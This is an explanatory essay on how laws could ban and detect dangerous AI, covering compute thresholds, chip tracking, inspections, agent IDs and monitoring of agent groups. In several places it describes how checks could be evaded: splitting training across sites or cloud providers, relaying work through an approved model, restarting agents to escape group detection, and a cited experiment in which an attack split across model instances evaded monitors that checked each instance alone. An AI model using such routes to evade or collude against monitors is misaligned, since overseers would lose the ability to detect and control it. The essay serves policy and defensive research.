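No jurisdiction appears to ban a general-purpose AI model because of its size, method or overall ability. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold only to assign duties. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, a developer can contest this presumption by showing that the model isn't capable enough to pose such a risk. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities.

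Models with this status remain legal, though their developers have extra duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission could therefore take a model off the European market because its developer broke the rules, even though no law forbids the model's design. The Commission's AI Office first used its powers of investigation on 29 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office can send such requests only to developers it knows about.

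The Act's outright bans apply to practices, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A recent addition bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*).

British law comes closer to banning a design. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing", including a program or electronic information, that is made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. One aim is to stop people optimising AI models for this purpose, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. Someone could break this law by keeping such a model on a disk without running it. However, the offence was not yet in force in July 2026. It also depends on what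 someone made or adapted the model to do, and it gives little guidance on how to define a forbidden system with many uses.

The broader bans remain proposals. The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee in November, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government won't support this one.

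### How a compute limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take

10²⁵ / rᵗ

after t years. The time until it takes only a tenth as much is log 10 / log r.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP becomes 10²⁴ |
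|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years |

Scher and colleagues use threefold, based on earlier research, but the true rate is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale of ability and estimated how quickly training had become more efficient. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, so threefold may be too low. The rate for a particular dangerous skill could also differ from the rate for general ability.

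Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. If a regulator adjusted the limit along a smooth curve, another such invention would leave the limit too high.

Bertuzzi (2026) says in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's threshold reflects the technology of 2023. After three years at the threefold rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²³, or about 5 × 10²² at the sixfold rate. Models as capable as those the threshold originally covered could now fall well below it. Meanwhile, developers keep training larger models, and in April Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. A fixed threshold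 can therefore cover more models over time while missing more of the abilities it was meant to cover.

Lawmakers can lower the limit. The EU's law requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, though in April it had not committed to doing so. The Sanders and Casar bill would have officials adjust its 10²⁵ threshold every year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed that member countries review the limit at least annually.

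But as the limit falls, it eventually covers computing that is hard to monitor. The MIRI draft would allow groups of up to 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If progress cuts the computing needed to a third each year, an ability that first took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²³ after 2.1 years, which those chips could perform in about 73 days. After another 2.1 years, they would need about a week.

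This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods. If that restriction worked, the compute limit could stay useful for much longer. But the limit would then depend on a rule that is harder to monitor, because outsiders can spot a data centre more easily than they can spot someone working out a more efficient way to use it.

### Altered models and small copies

A model that is legal when released can become dangerous after someone modifies it. The MIRI draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them but might be able to stop large modifications.

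Small modifications are harder to stop. A single H100 performs roughly 10²⁰ FLOP in a day, about a hundredth of the amount at which monitoring would begin. If a day's training on one chip is enough to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, the draft's limits wouldn't cover the change. The owner could also give the model new tools or instructions, which don't change its weights and so don't count as training.

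By contrast, the Sanders and Casar bill also bans systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden ability. This covers a released model before anyone alters it, but it also means that a legal model could become illegal, without any change to its weights, if a researcher found an easy way to add the missing ability.

A developer can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, a method called distillation. The small model may acquire much of the larger model's skill in a narrow field. If the large model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the small one takes 5 × 10²¹, the small one falls below every limit in the MIRI draft, including the level at which a developer must use approved methods.

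One remedy is to count the large model's training as part of the small one's. This would outlaw every small model trained on an illegally large model's answers, but it might also outlaw a harmless model whose developer unknowingly collected some of those answers from the web. Another remedy is to look at where a model came from. The EU's guidelines already treat a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. That works when one company makes both models and keeps records, but an outsider who copied a model by asking it questions would have no reason to declare its origin.

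An ability rule avoids these problems in principle, because the small model is illegal if it can do what the rule forbids, whatever its history. But someone still has to find the model and test it.

### A dangerous group of legal agents

Suppose three companies each run a licensed agent. One agent finds flaws in software, another writes programs that exploit them, and a third rents servers. Together they could shut down a country's hospitals, though none could do so alone. Each agent has passed its tests, and each company has obeyed every rule about training.

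Regulators have no sensible way to apply a compute limit to this group. If training each model took 4 × 10²³ FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁴, just over the limit in the MIRI draft. But adding the figures would also forbid three agents of the same size from working together on a financial report. The problem is worse when the agents are copies, as with the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board in July, nearly all of which were instances of one model. Counting that model's training once would treat the group like a single agent, while counting it again for every instance would make any popular chatbot illegal.

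A rule about methods would probably miss the group too. Agents can form a group just by exchanging messages, and the MIRI draft's definition of the methods used to create leading models excludes techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. The draft also includes a general promise not to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. That promise might cover some groups, but it doesn't specify what an inspector should look for.

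Ability rules are more likely to work if the law treats the group as one system. ControlAI defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, and a court could read that to include a group. The court would still need someone to hold responsible. In July, OpenAI owned all the agents, but the three companies in this example may never have dealt with one another. ControlAI's draft requires intention or recklessness for its main offence of developing superintelligence, and it offers a defence to individuals who did not mean to take part and could not reasonably have known they were.

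A licensing rule also fails, because every agent is licensed. A ban on attacking hospitals applies to the group, but the group doesn't break it until the attack begins.

If step 1 of the four-step argument is true, no design is dangerous by itself, so a ban on designs would forbid systems that are harmless alone while permitting dangerous combinations. If step 1 is false, the ban makes more sense, but a network monitor may never detect the forbidden system.

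Lawmakers could partly solve this problem by forbidding a design because of what it adds to a group. A law could require a licence for very capable routers, which supplied most of the gain in the earlier three-step example, or restrict training that teaches agents to cooperate without supervision. But businesses want the same features for harmless work, so the law would need to distinguish dangerous coordination from ordinary coordination.

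Testing every combination in advance isn't practical either. Just 1,000 permitted agents could form more than 166 million different groups of three, and the group that formed in July was much larger than three. A regulator would first have to find the groups that actually form, then concentrate on those.

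## Detecting forbidden training and hidden computing

Training a large model takes chips, electricity, a building and people, all of which leave signs even if the finished model never interacts with another system. A search for hardware might therefore catch a developer that trains a forbidden model and keeps it offline, which a network monitor would miss.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten ways to search for forbidden training and hidden computing. A government can use five of them without anyone's consent: satellite images, reports from insiders, energy data, customs records and financial records. Governments already use these for other purposes, such as watching nuclear sites and catching fraud. Three more are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which need the agreement of the country concerned.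 The last two need chips that report their location or activity. These methods need more research, and nobody knows how well they would work in practice.

### How small a forbidden project could be

Most of these methods work best on large sites, so it matters how much a small one could do. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100 chips for a year. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, takes an H100's speed as 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed. With 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, the total is

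1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This much computing is above the EU's threshold for extra duties and 13 times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. By one estimate, it is about a fifth of the amount used to train GPT-5.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 150 megawatts, including servers and network equipment. At that rate, 1,000 would use 1.5 megawatts, though other estimates are closer to 1 megawatt. A site with 100,000 H100s could do in under four days what a site with 1,000 does in a year, but it would need a hundred times as much power.

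The small site would cost about $50 million at the chip, server and network prices used in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Few criminals could afford that, but many companies and most governments could.

### Following the chips

New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, and could halt production if the tracking failed. They consider only whether this is technically possible, not whether governments would agree to it.

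Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, which left about 3.4 million with smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden site could then hold at most about a million chips, which could still do a thousand times the work in the estimate above if they were as fast as H100s.

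A register that made owners report every purchase, sale and disposal of chips would narrow the gap, but it is still a proposal. Its records would show who owned a chip but not what the chip was doing, and an owner could fail to report chips bought before the register began.

Location checks would help to keep a register honest. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer returns after t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

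d ≤ ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. An answer that takes ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Slow equipment can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer, so answers to several servers can narrow down the region. The owner could still cheat by extracting the key, and Shavit says that hardware experts generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to a chip to be able to defeat its security features.

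The United States may soon require something like this. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, 4 December 2026) reported that senior lawmakers had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

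The industry disputes whether location checks are ready. In March, its trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that staff from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, told him privately that they could do it but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

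The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling to China, so it would do little to expose forbidden training elsewhere. The committee version that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, not chips that stay in the United States. It also gives the government up to a year to impose one of several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because owners who expect a visit can move the evidence first.

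### Power, heat and buildings

Satellites can find a data centre by its cooling equipment, and a power company can find one by its steady use of electricity. Both methods are less reliable for smaller sites. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, which assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centres at least this large |
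|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 worldwide |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones. Even so, the thousand-chip project is well below the size at which satellite detection has proved reliable.

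Electricity records have a similar problem. Data centres use about the same amount of power day and night, unlike most businesses, which use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores also run around the clock, and a 0.1-megawatt site looks like any of millions of ordinary business customers. Some large sites may also be missing from utility records because they have their own power stations, although the power stations would be easy to spot. Under a law Trump signed in December, new American data centres must plan to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

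Deliberate hiding makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could not be fully confident that no hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips exists. Teague and colleagues found that if 100,000 chips were hidden on the seabed, the sea would disperse their heat so well that a heat sensor would probably miss it, except in calm, shallow water.

Building an underwater site would be much more visible than running it. It would need pressure hulls from a small number of known shipyards and cables laid by one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, most of which broadcast their positions. Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is more likely to hide a site underground or in an ordinary-looking factory.

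More efficient training makes sites harder to find even if nobody hides them. If efficiency triples each year, as MIRI assumes, the thousand-chip project would fit in the container in the table's last row after about two years. Restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend, but inspectors would need different kinds of evidence to enforce them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms. Some target secret projects, and others target the declared organisations where the risk is highest.

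### Renting chips instead of buying them

A developer can rent a data centre instead of owning one. The cloud company then knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, and has a name and a payment on record. A rule could require it to verify its large customers' identities and report them, as banks do. Koopmanschap and Barten found such checks in only two of the eight proposals they compared.

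Customer checks would work well against a developer that rents all its chips from one company under its own name. They would miss a developer that owns its chips, and they might miss one that splits its work among providers. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, needs about 80 H100s for a year. A customer that rents all 80 might attract attention, but four customers that each rent 20 from different companies probably would not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such runs are difficult to detect unless the providers share information. Providers have commercial reasons not to share it, and customers have privacy reasons to object if they do.

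Four separate groups of chips are useful only if they can train one model together, and for that they have to exchange data.

### Traffic between sites

In ordinary training, each chip processes different examples, and after each step the chips combine their results into one update to the weights. Inside a data centre, very fast cables carry these updates. If the chips are at different sites, the updates have to travel between sites, and an internet provider could measure that traffic.

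How much traffic there is depends on how often the sites share. Suppose a model has N weights, each stored in b bytes, and a training step takes s seconds. If each site sends a full update once every k steps, its average traffic in bits per second is

R = 8Nb / (ks)

For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one update is 200 gigabytes. If each training step takes ten seconds and each site sends an update after every step, each site sends 160 gigabits per second. A monitor would almost certainly notice this, because it is far more than an ordinary business sends. If each site sends an update only every 500 steps, the average falls to 0.32 gigabits per second, which is about the download speed of an average American home connection, though home uploads are slower.

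DiLoCo is a method for training in this second way. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average the changes to their copies. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo has cut communication by a factor of up to 500. Compressing the updates reduces the traffic further, so it can fall below the estimated 0.32 gigabits.

A limit on traffic volume therefore can't serve as the test for forbidden training. If officials set it high, they will catch only developers who share updates after every step. If they set it low enough to catch DiLoCo, they will also flag enormous numbers of people who stream video or back up their files. Officials can't tell these uses apart by reading the data, because most internet traffic is encrypted. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as "very low" in effectiveness against both private groups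 and states. Training a forbidden model at a single site also produces no traffic between sites for providers to monitor.

But training across sites also has limits. The largest published run that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, had 72.7 billion weights and used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the limit in the MIRI draft and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* reviews studies of DiLoCo on models of up to ten billion weights, which mostly measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they did practical tasks.

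The copies of the model also diverge between updates, and averaging them wastes some of the work. In Rahman's model, a run split between two sites keeps about 80% of its efficiency, while some runs split among hundreds keep about 15%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that training can become unstable if the sites fail to synchronise, and presents a method that tolerates such failures better.

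Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, nevertheless concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit with groups of chips too small to require registration. He puts the hardware cost of breaking the MIRI draft's limit at under $2 million. His conclusion is convincing for small runs, because Covenant-72B came within a factor of about two of the MIRI draft's limit. For the largest runs it relies on extrapolation, because he fitted the main efficiency figures to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then applied them to models and networks many times larger.

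Rahman's remedies mostly concern chips and people. The MIRI draft bases registration of groups of chips on their speed alone, and he would add a limit on their total memory. In his model, this would make a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about 50% more and require about five times as many sites. More sites require more purchases and more staff, any of whom might talk. American law already gives people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and in one case three people shared $83 million. Rahman expects a similar scheme to work well against private groups but poorly against a state that can watch or threaten its own staff.

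### Inspecting what the chips have done

The methods described so far look for undeclared computing. Inspectors also need to know what declared data centres are used for, because legal and illegal training runs use the same machines. Shavit's proposal addresses this in three stages.

First, each chip saves a copy of part of its memory at random times. During training, that memory holds some of the model's weights. The chip also stores a hash of the copy, a short code that would no longer match the copy if anyone altered it. The times must be random so that the owner can't load harmless weights just before each copy.

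Second, the developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and the weights at various stages. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the record of the run that led to those weights. The inspector then checks whether that run would have produced them. Shavit thinks it would be very hard to invent a false record that led to exactly the same weights. If so, the developer has to reveal the real run or visibly fail to explain the hash.

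Third, inspectors visit a random sample of chips to confirm that the owner still has them and has not tampered with them. They don't need to visit them all. If a share q of the chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that n random inspections all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the run with 90% probability, the inspectors need

n ≥ log 0.1 / log(1 − q)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them all year on a training run that has already passed the limit. Shavit assumes that a chip saves its memory every ten days on average, so after a month each chip used in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one incriminating copy. A chip picked at random from the company's stock then has about a 0.95% chance of holding one, and about 240 inspections in the year are enough. If the 1,000 chips could be anywhere among the world's 20.2 million, the number rises to about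 49,000. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 50 inspectors could do this. Finding the run within a month would take about 600, roughly twice the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These numbers are encouragingly small, but they apply only to chips that the inspectors know about and that keep the required logs. Shavit's design also has several unsolved problems. AI chips do other work too, such as climate modelling, and inspectors have no simple way to tell which kind of job a chip was running. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The system would also miss small training runs on graphics chips sold for gaming.

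Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to reduce the reliance on any single method. They describe six layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices on the cables between chips, which compare the data passing through with what the owner declared
- sensors that measure things such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing
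- programmes that protect and encourage whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The devices on the cables also measure traffic, but they do so inside a known data centre with the owner's cooperation, so they can examine the content, which an internet provider can't. Like the sensors, they might work with existing chips. But Baker and colleagues say that many of these technologies don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them. They add that a cheat could probably get around the first three layers until there is much more research. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

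Several imperfect checks can be strong together if they miss different things. Baker and colleagues call their layers largely independent, but the layers are likely to fail together against a small hidden site. A site with fewer chips needs less power and cooling, makes fewer purchases and has fewer staff who might talk. A chip that never entered the register also escapes the sampling and the devices on the cables. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the thousand-chip project would be at or below the bottom of its range.

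### The dispute over a verifiable pause

In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Leading developers in several countries would stop under the same conditions, and each could check that the others had stopped. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, replies that this plan assumes, without saying so, that the most capable AI will always need large training runs on computers that are easy to identify. If that is wrong, he argues, inspectors would have no giant installation to watch and no clear threshold to enforce. He adds that Anthropic admits that arms-control systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

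Goertzel bases his objection partly on his own design, Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve through trial and error. He says training its neural networks takes less central coordination than training today's language models, so Hyperon could run on scattered, ordinary computers. If it reached the level of the best models, hardware monitoring would lose most of its value.

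Hyperon has not yet been shown to match the leading models. Its inventor, Goertzel, writes that he is "increasingly optimistic" that his team will overtake the large companies' models in important practical ways, but he has a stake in its success and gives no test results that would let anyone judge the claim. Every leading model whose training is publicly known came from a large concentration of chips.

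His objection also creates a problem for his own plan. He expects a copy of Hyperon cut off from the main network to lose much of its power, which is a version of step 2. But if advanced AI can run on ordinary computers, an isolated builder can do more with the same budget, and the condition C(B, T) < θ becomes harder to meet. Goertzel accepts part of this, conceding that a state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages elsewhere, and that in biology an attacker may need only a brief lead in one field.

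Anthropic's proposal also requires less than finding every hidden computer. The frontier companies and their main data centres are known, and confirming that a known site is idle is much easier than finding an unknown one. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a building at once. A pause could therefore be verifiable for the largest projects even if small ones escaped detection. Whether that would be enough depends on what a small project could achieve while the large ones were paused.

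The most direct evidence for Goertzel's view over Anthropic's would be a system that was trained entirely on scattered, ordinary machines and matched the best models in independent tests. The developer would have to account for all the computing used, including the training of any larger model the system was distilled from. A published training run across many sites at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, without a large loss of quality, would also support Goertzel, even if it used ordinary language-model methods rather than Hyperon.

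Anthropic's assumption would look stronger if dangerous abilities kept appearing first in the largest training runs and took years to reach small ones. Researchers could measure this by recording, each year, the smallest amount of training needed for a model to pass a fixed test of a dangerous skill. If that amount fell slowly, governments would have time to build the inspections. If it fell tenfold every year or two, a pause might be verifiable at first but no longer verifiable by the time the inspections were ready.

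The inspections also need testing. Wasil et al. and Baker et al. both call for exercises in which one team tries to defeat the checks and another tries to make them work. In one such exercise, searchers could try to find a hidden site of a thousand chips.

Even a perfect system for detecting training would not find copies of a forbidden model that already exists. Shavit points out that people can copy such a model's weights without detection and run them on consumer hardware. A copy may never run in a large data centre, so anyone looking for it would have to recognise it by what it does.

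## Detecting forbidden agents and dangerous groups of agents

An agent that runs on a forbidden model may need to open a bank account, rent a server or ask another agent for help. If it tries to open an account, the bank sees a request, an internet address and whatever name the agent gives. A legal agent, an ordinary program or a person could produce all three, so the bank can't tell from them that the agent runs on a forbidden model.

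### What an identifier can establish

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each AI instance an ID, much as every aircraft has a tail number that lets a regulator look up its history. Each ID would contain a unique string and facts about the instance, such as which company runs it, what safety certificates it holds and what incidents it has caused. The paper treats an instance as roughly one chat session, so two customers' sessions with the same chatbot would have different IDs. An investigator could then single out one session that an attacker has hijacked while all the others work normally.

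An ID is useful only if other people can rely on it. An attacker might alter it in transit, which ordinary web encryption protects against, or forge one in a company's name, which digital signatures protect against. An attacker might also attach a genuine ID to a different instance. To counter this, a company can bind the ID to each of the agent's outputs, using existing methods for tracing where content came from. But a signature proves only who made a statement, so a company that is breaking the law can still sign a false description of its own agent.

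*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), on which Chan also worked, distinguishes an agent's ID from two things the ID might contain. Identity binding links the agent to a person or company with legal standing, and certification gives some assurance about how the agent behaves. With binding, a shop might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while a court could obtain that person's name.

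With identity binding, a victim knows whom to sue but doesn't know the agent's design. A company could register one agent that runs a licensed model and another that runs a forbidden one, and both entries would name the same owner.

Some agents in use have no clear legal owner on record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a platform that recognises an agent by the program that called it and by its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it runs. The platform doesn't explicitly link the agent to a registered person or company. South and colleagues have proposed a technical foundation for such a link. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, common standards for logging in to online services, so that agents can carry their own credentials.

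Researchers disagree about what should happen to an agent without an ID. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and think services should still accept such agents, though a payment service might limit how many requests they can make. Tomašev and colleagues want a stricter rule for the agent markets they propose. Before an agent could trade, its owner would have to register it in a central directory and prove their own legal identity. The same would apply to any agent it helped to create.

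Under the voluntary scheme, a missing ID doesn't prove that an agent is forbidden. The compulsory scheme would shut out unregistered forbidden agents, but it would also shut out hobbyists who run harmless open-weight models at home. An owner could get past either scheme by registering a forbidden agent through a shell company and describing it falsely.

### Logs and attestation

An inspector who doubts a description can ask for records of what the agent did. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a log that owners can add to but not secretly edit. A function H computes a hash hᵢ from each entry eᵢ and the hash before it:

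hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash and every later hash no longer match. The owner could recalculate those hashes, so an outsider has to keep a copy of a recent one. Anyone can then check the log against that copy to confirm that nobody has altered the old entries. An agent could still pass this check while using a second connection that isn't recorded. Someone also has to read the log, which OpenAI's monitors were not doing in July.

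**Attestation** gives more direct evidence of an agent's design. When a server loads the agent's model, a secure chip computes a hash of the weights and software and signs it with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. A bank can check the signed hash against a list of approved models before letting the agent open an account.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a hash of the weights a "partial identifier" because every agent from the same release has the same hash. Although this makes the hash a poor way to trace a particular agent, it is a good way to check a design, because a regulator mainly needs to know which model is running.

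A list of forbidden models would work badly because changing a single weight changes a model's hash, so the altered copy would no longer match the list. A list of approved models would exclude that copy, but it would also exclude every harmless model that nobody has tested. Nobody can tell from a hash what an unfamiliar model can do, so attestation is only as reliable as the testing used to compile the list.

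A simpler way around attestation would be for an approved model to pass every hard question to a forbidden model and repeat the answers. The bank would receive a true statement about the approved model, but the forbidden model would be doing the work. A person with an ordinary account could also relay the messages. To rule this out, inspectors would have to go into the building and check everything that enters the approved machine.

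### Agents outside the register

Recognising an unregistered agent takes investigation, as it did on the German-language wiki, and counting such agents is even harder. About 3,700 names appear on that wiki, but the number of agents could be higher or lower, since one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

Tests that separate people from machines don't solve the problem either. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that not all non-human activity may come from AI agents. Some may come from search engine crawlers, and a website may have thousands of automated visitors that contain no AI. The paper also notes that the puzzles websites use to keep out bots detect non-humans without identifying them, and that better AI may make the puzzles useless.

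A register helps investigators find forbidden agents mainly by reducing the number of agents without an ID. If nearly every legal agent has one, investigators can concentrate on the rest, but if few do, a forbidden agent is hard to pick out from the many legal agents that also lack IDs.

### Signs that a group has become dangerous

None of these checks would expose a dangerous group of licensed agents, because every member has an owner, an honest log and an approved model. The evidence would have to come from what the agents do together. Tomašev and colleagues propose to look for it in four steps:

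1. Record which agents deal with one another, and draw the interaction graph.
2. Search the graph for small groups that stay together and exchange a great deal, which might become an "intelligence core".
3. Track the hardest tasks that groups complete, and compare them with what the members can do alone.
4. Watch for sudden jumps in ability, especially if the group is also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

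These steps are designed for a closed market in which an operator controls every connection to the outside. The operator would have a nearly complete record of who dealt with whom, which nobody has for the open internet.

A small invented example shows what the second step can find. Eight agents, A to H, work in the same market. A, B, C and D all deal with one another. The rest form a chain: D deals with E, E with F, F with G, and G with H. If a group of k agents has m lines between its members, its density is

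2m / k(k − 1)

which is the share of possible lines that actually exist.

| Group | Lines | Possible lines | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight agents | 10 | 28 | 36% |
| A, B, C and D | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| E, F, G and H | 3 | 6 | 50% |

A program that searches for dense groups would pick out A, B, C and D. If it picked out the same four every week and they exchanged large amounts of data, they would fit the description of an intelligence core.

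If A reads invoices, B approves payments, C updates the accounts and D prepares the tax return, they would produce exactly the same graph as four agents that find software flaws, write attacks, rent servers and choose targets. A busy accounts department would normally have dense, stable connections and frequent messages. The dangerous group could even look less suspicious. If three of its agents reported only to the fourth, it would have three of the six possible lines, the same density as the harmless chain.

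A flagged group may not have broken any rule. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect, from unlawful behaviour and from the smaller set of acts that are crimes. Two agents that push up prices in a way no law forbids would only be deviant. Density is even weaker evidence, because the accounts department is dense without being deviant.

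The third step can detect changes that don't appear in the graph. In the earlier example of a three-step task, a better router raised the group's chance of success from 4.9% to 73%. The same three agents could have exchanged the same number of messages before and after, so the graph might not have changed. A record of completed tasks would show the improvement.

Showing that the group can do something its members can't is harder. The operator would have to give each member the same task and as much computing power as the whole group used, then try smaller groups in case two or three agents were enough. Nobody can test every combination, so the operator can use the graph to choose which groups to test first. But relying on the graph may lead the operator to overlook a group that works through a single coordinator.

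Records of ordinary work also leave out any ability that no customer has asked a group of agents to use. A group might gain the ability to shut down a hospital's computers months before anyone asks it to. To find out sooner, an operator would have to set harmless test tasks that need the same skills.

The fourth step combines two signs, a jump in ability and a growth in resources. Each can happen for innocent reasons, such as a developer releasing a better model or a business doing well. A successful product launch can cause both, so seeing them together is a good reason to test a group but not proof that it is dangerous.

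### Agents that don't stay the same

Researchers developed social network analysis to study people. Tomašev and colleagues accept that its methods would need extending for agents, because owners can copy agents or delete and restart them, and agents can create helpers. Suppose that the owners of A, B, C and D replaced them every night with new instances that read the old ones' notes. The work would continue, but a monitor that looked for groups lasting several weeks would miss this group, because it would consist of four new agents each day.

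IDs could help with this. Chan and colleagues suggest linking the ID of each new instance to the ID of the instance that created it, so that a monitor could treat the whole chain of instances as one agent. This works only if the company reports the links honestly. A monitor could instead treat all of one owner's agents as a single point, but it could not detect any group that formed inside one company, as OpenAI's did.

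Experiments support the need for such links. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites work by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack among several instances of a model. Monitors that checked one instance at a time failed to detect the attack unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

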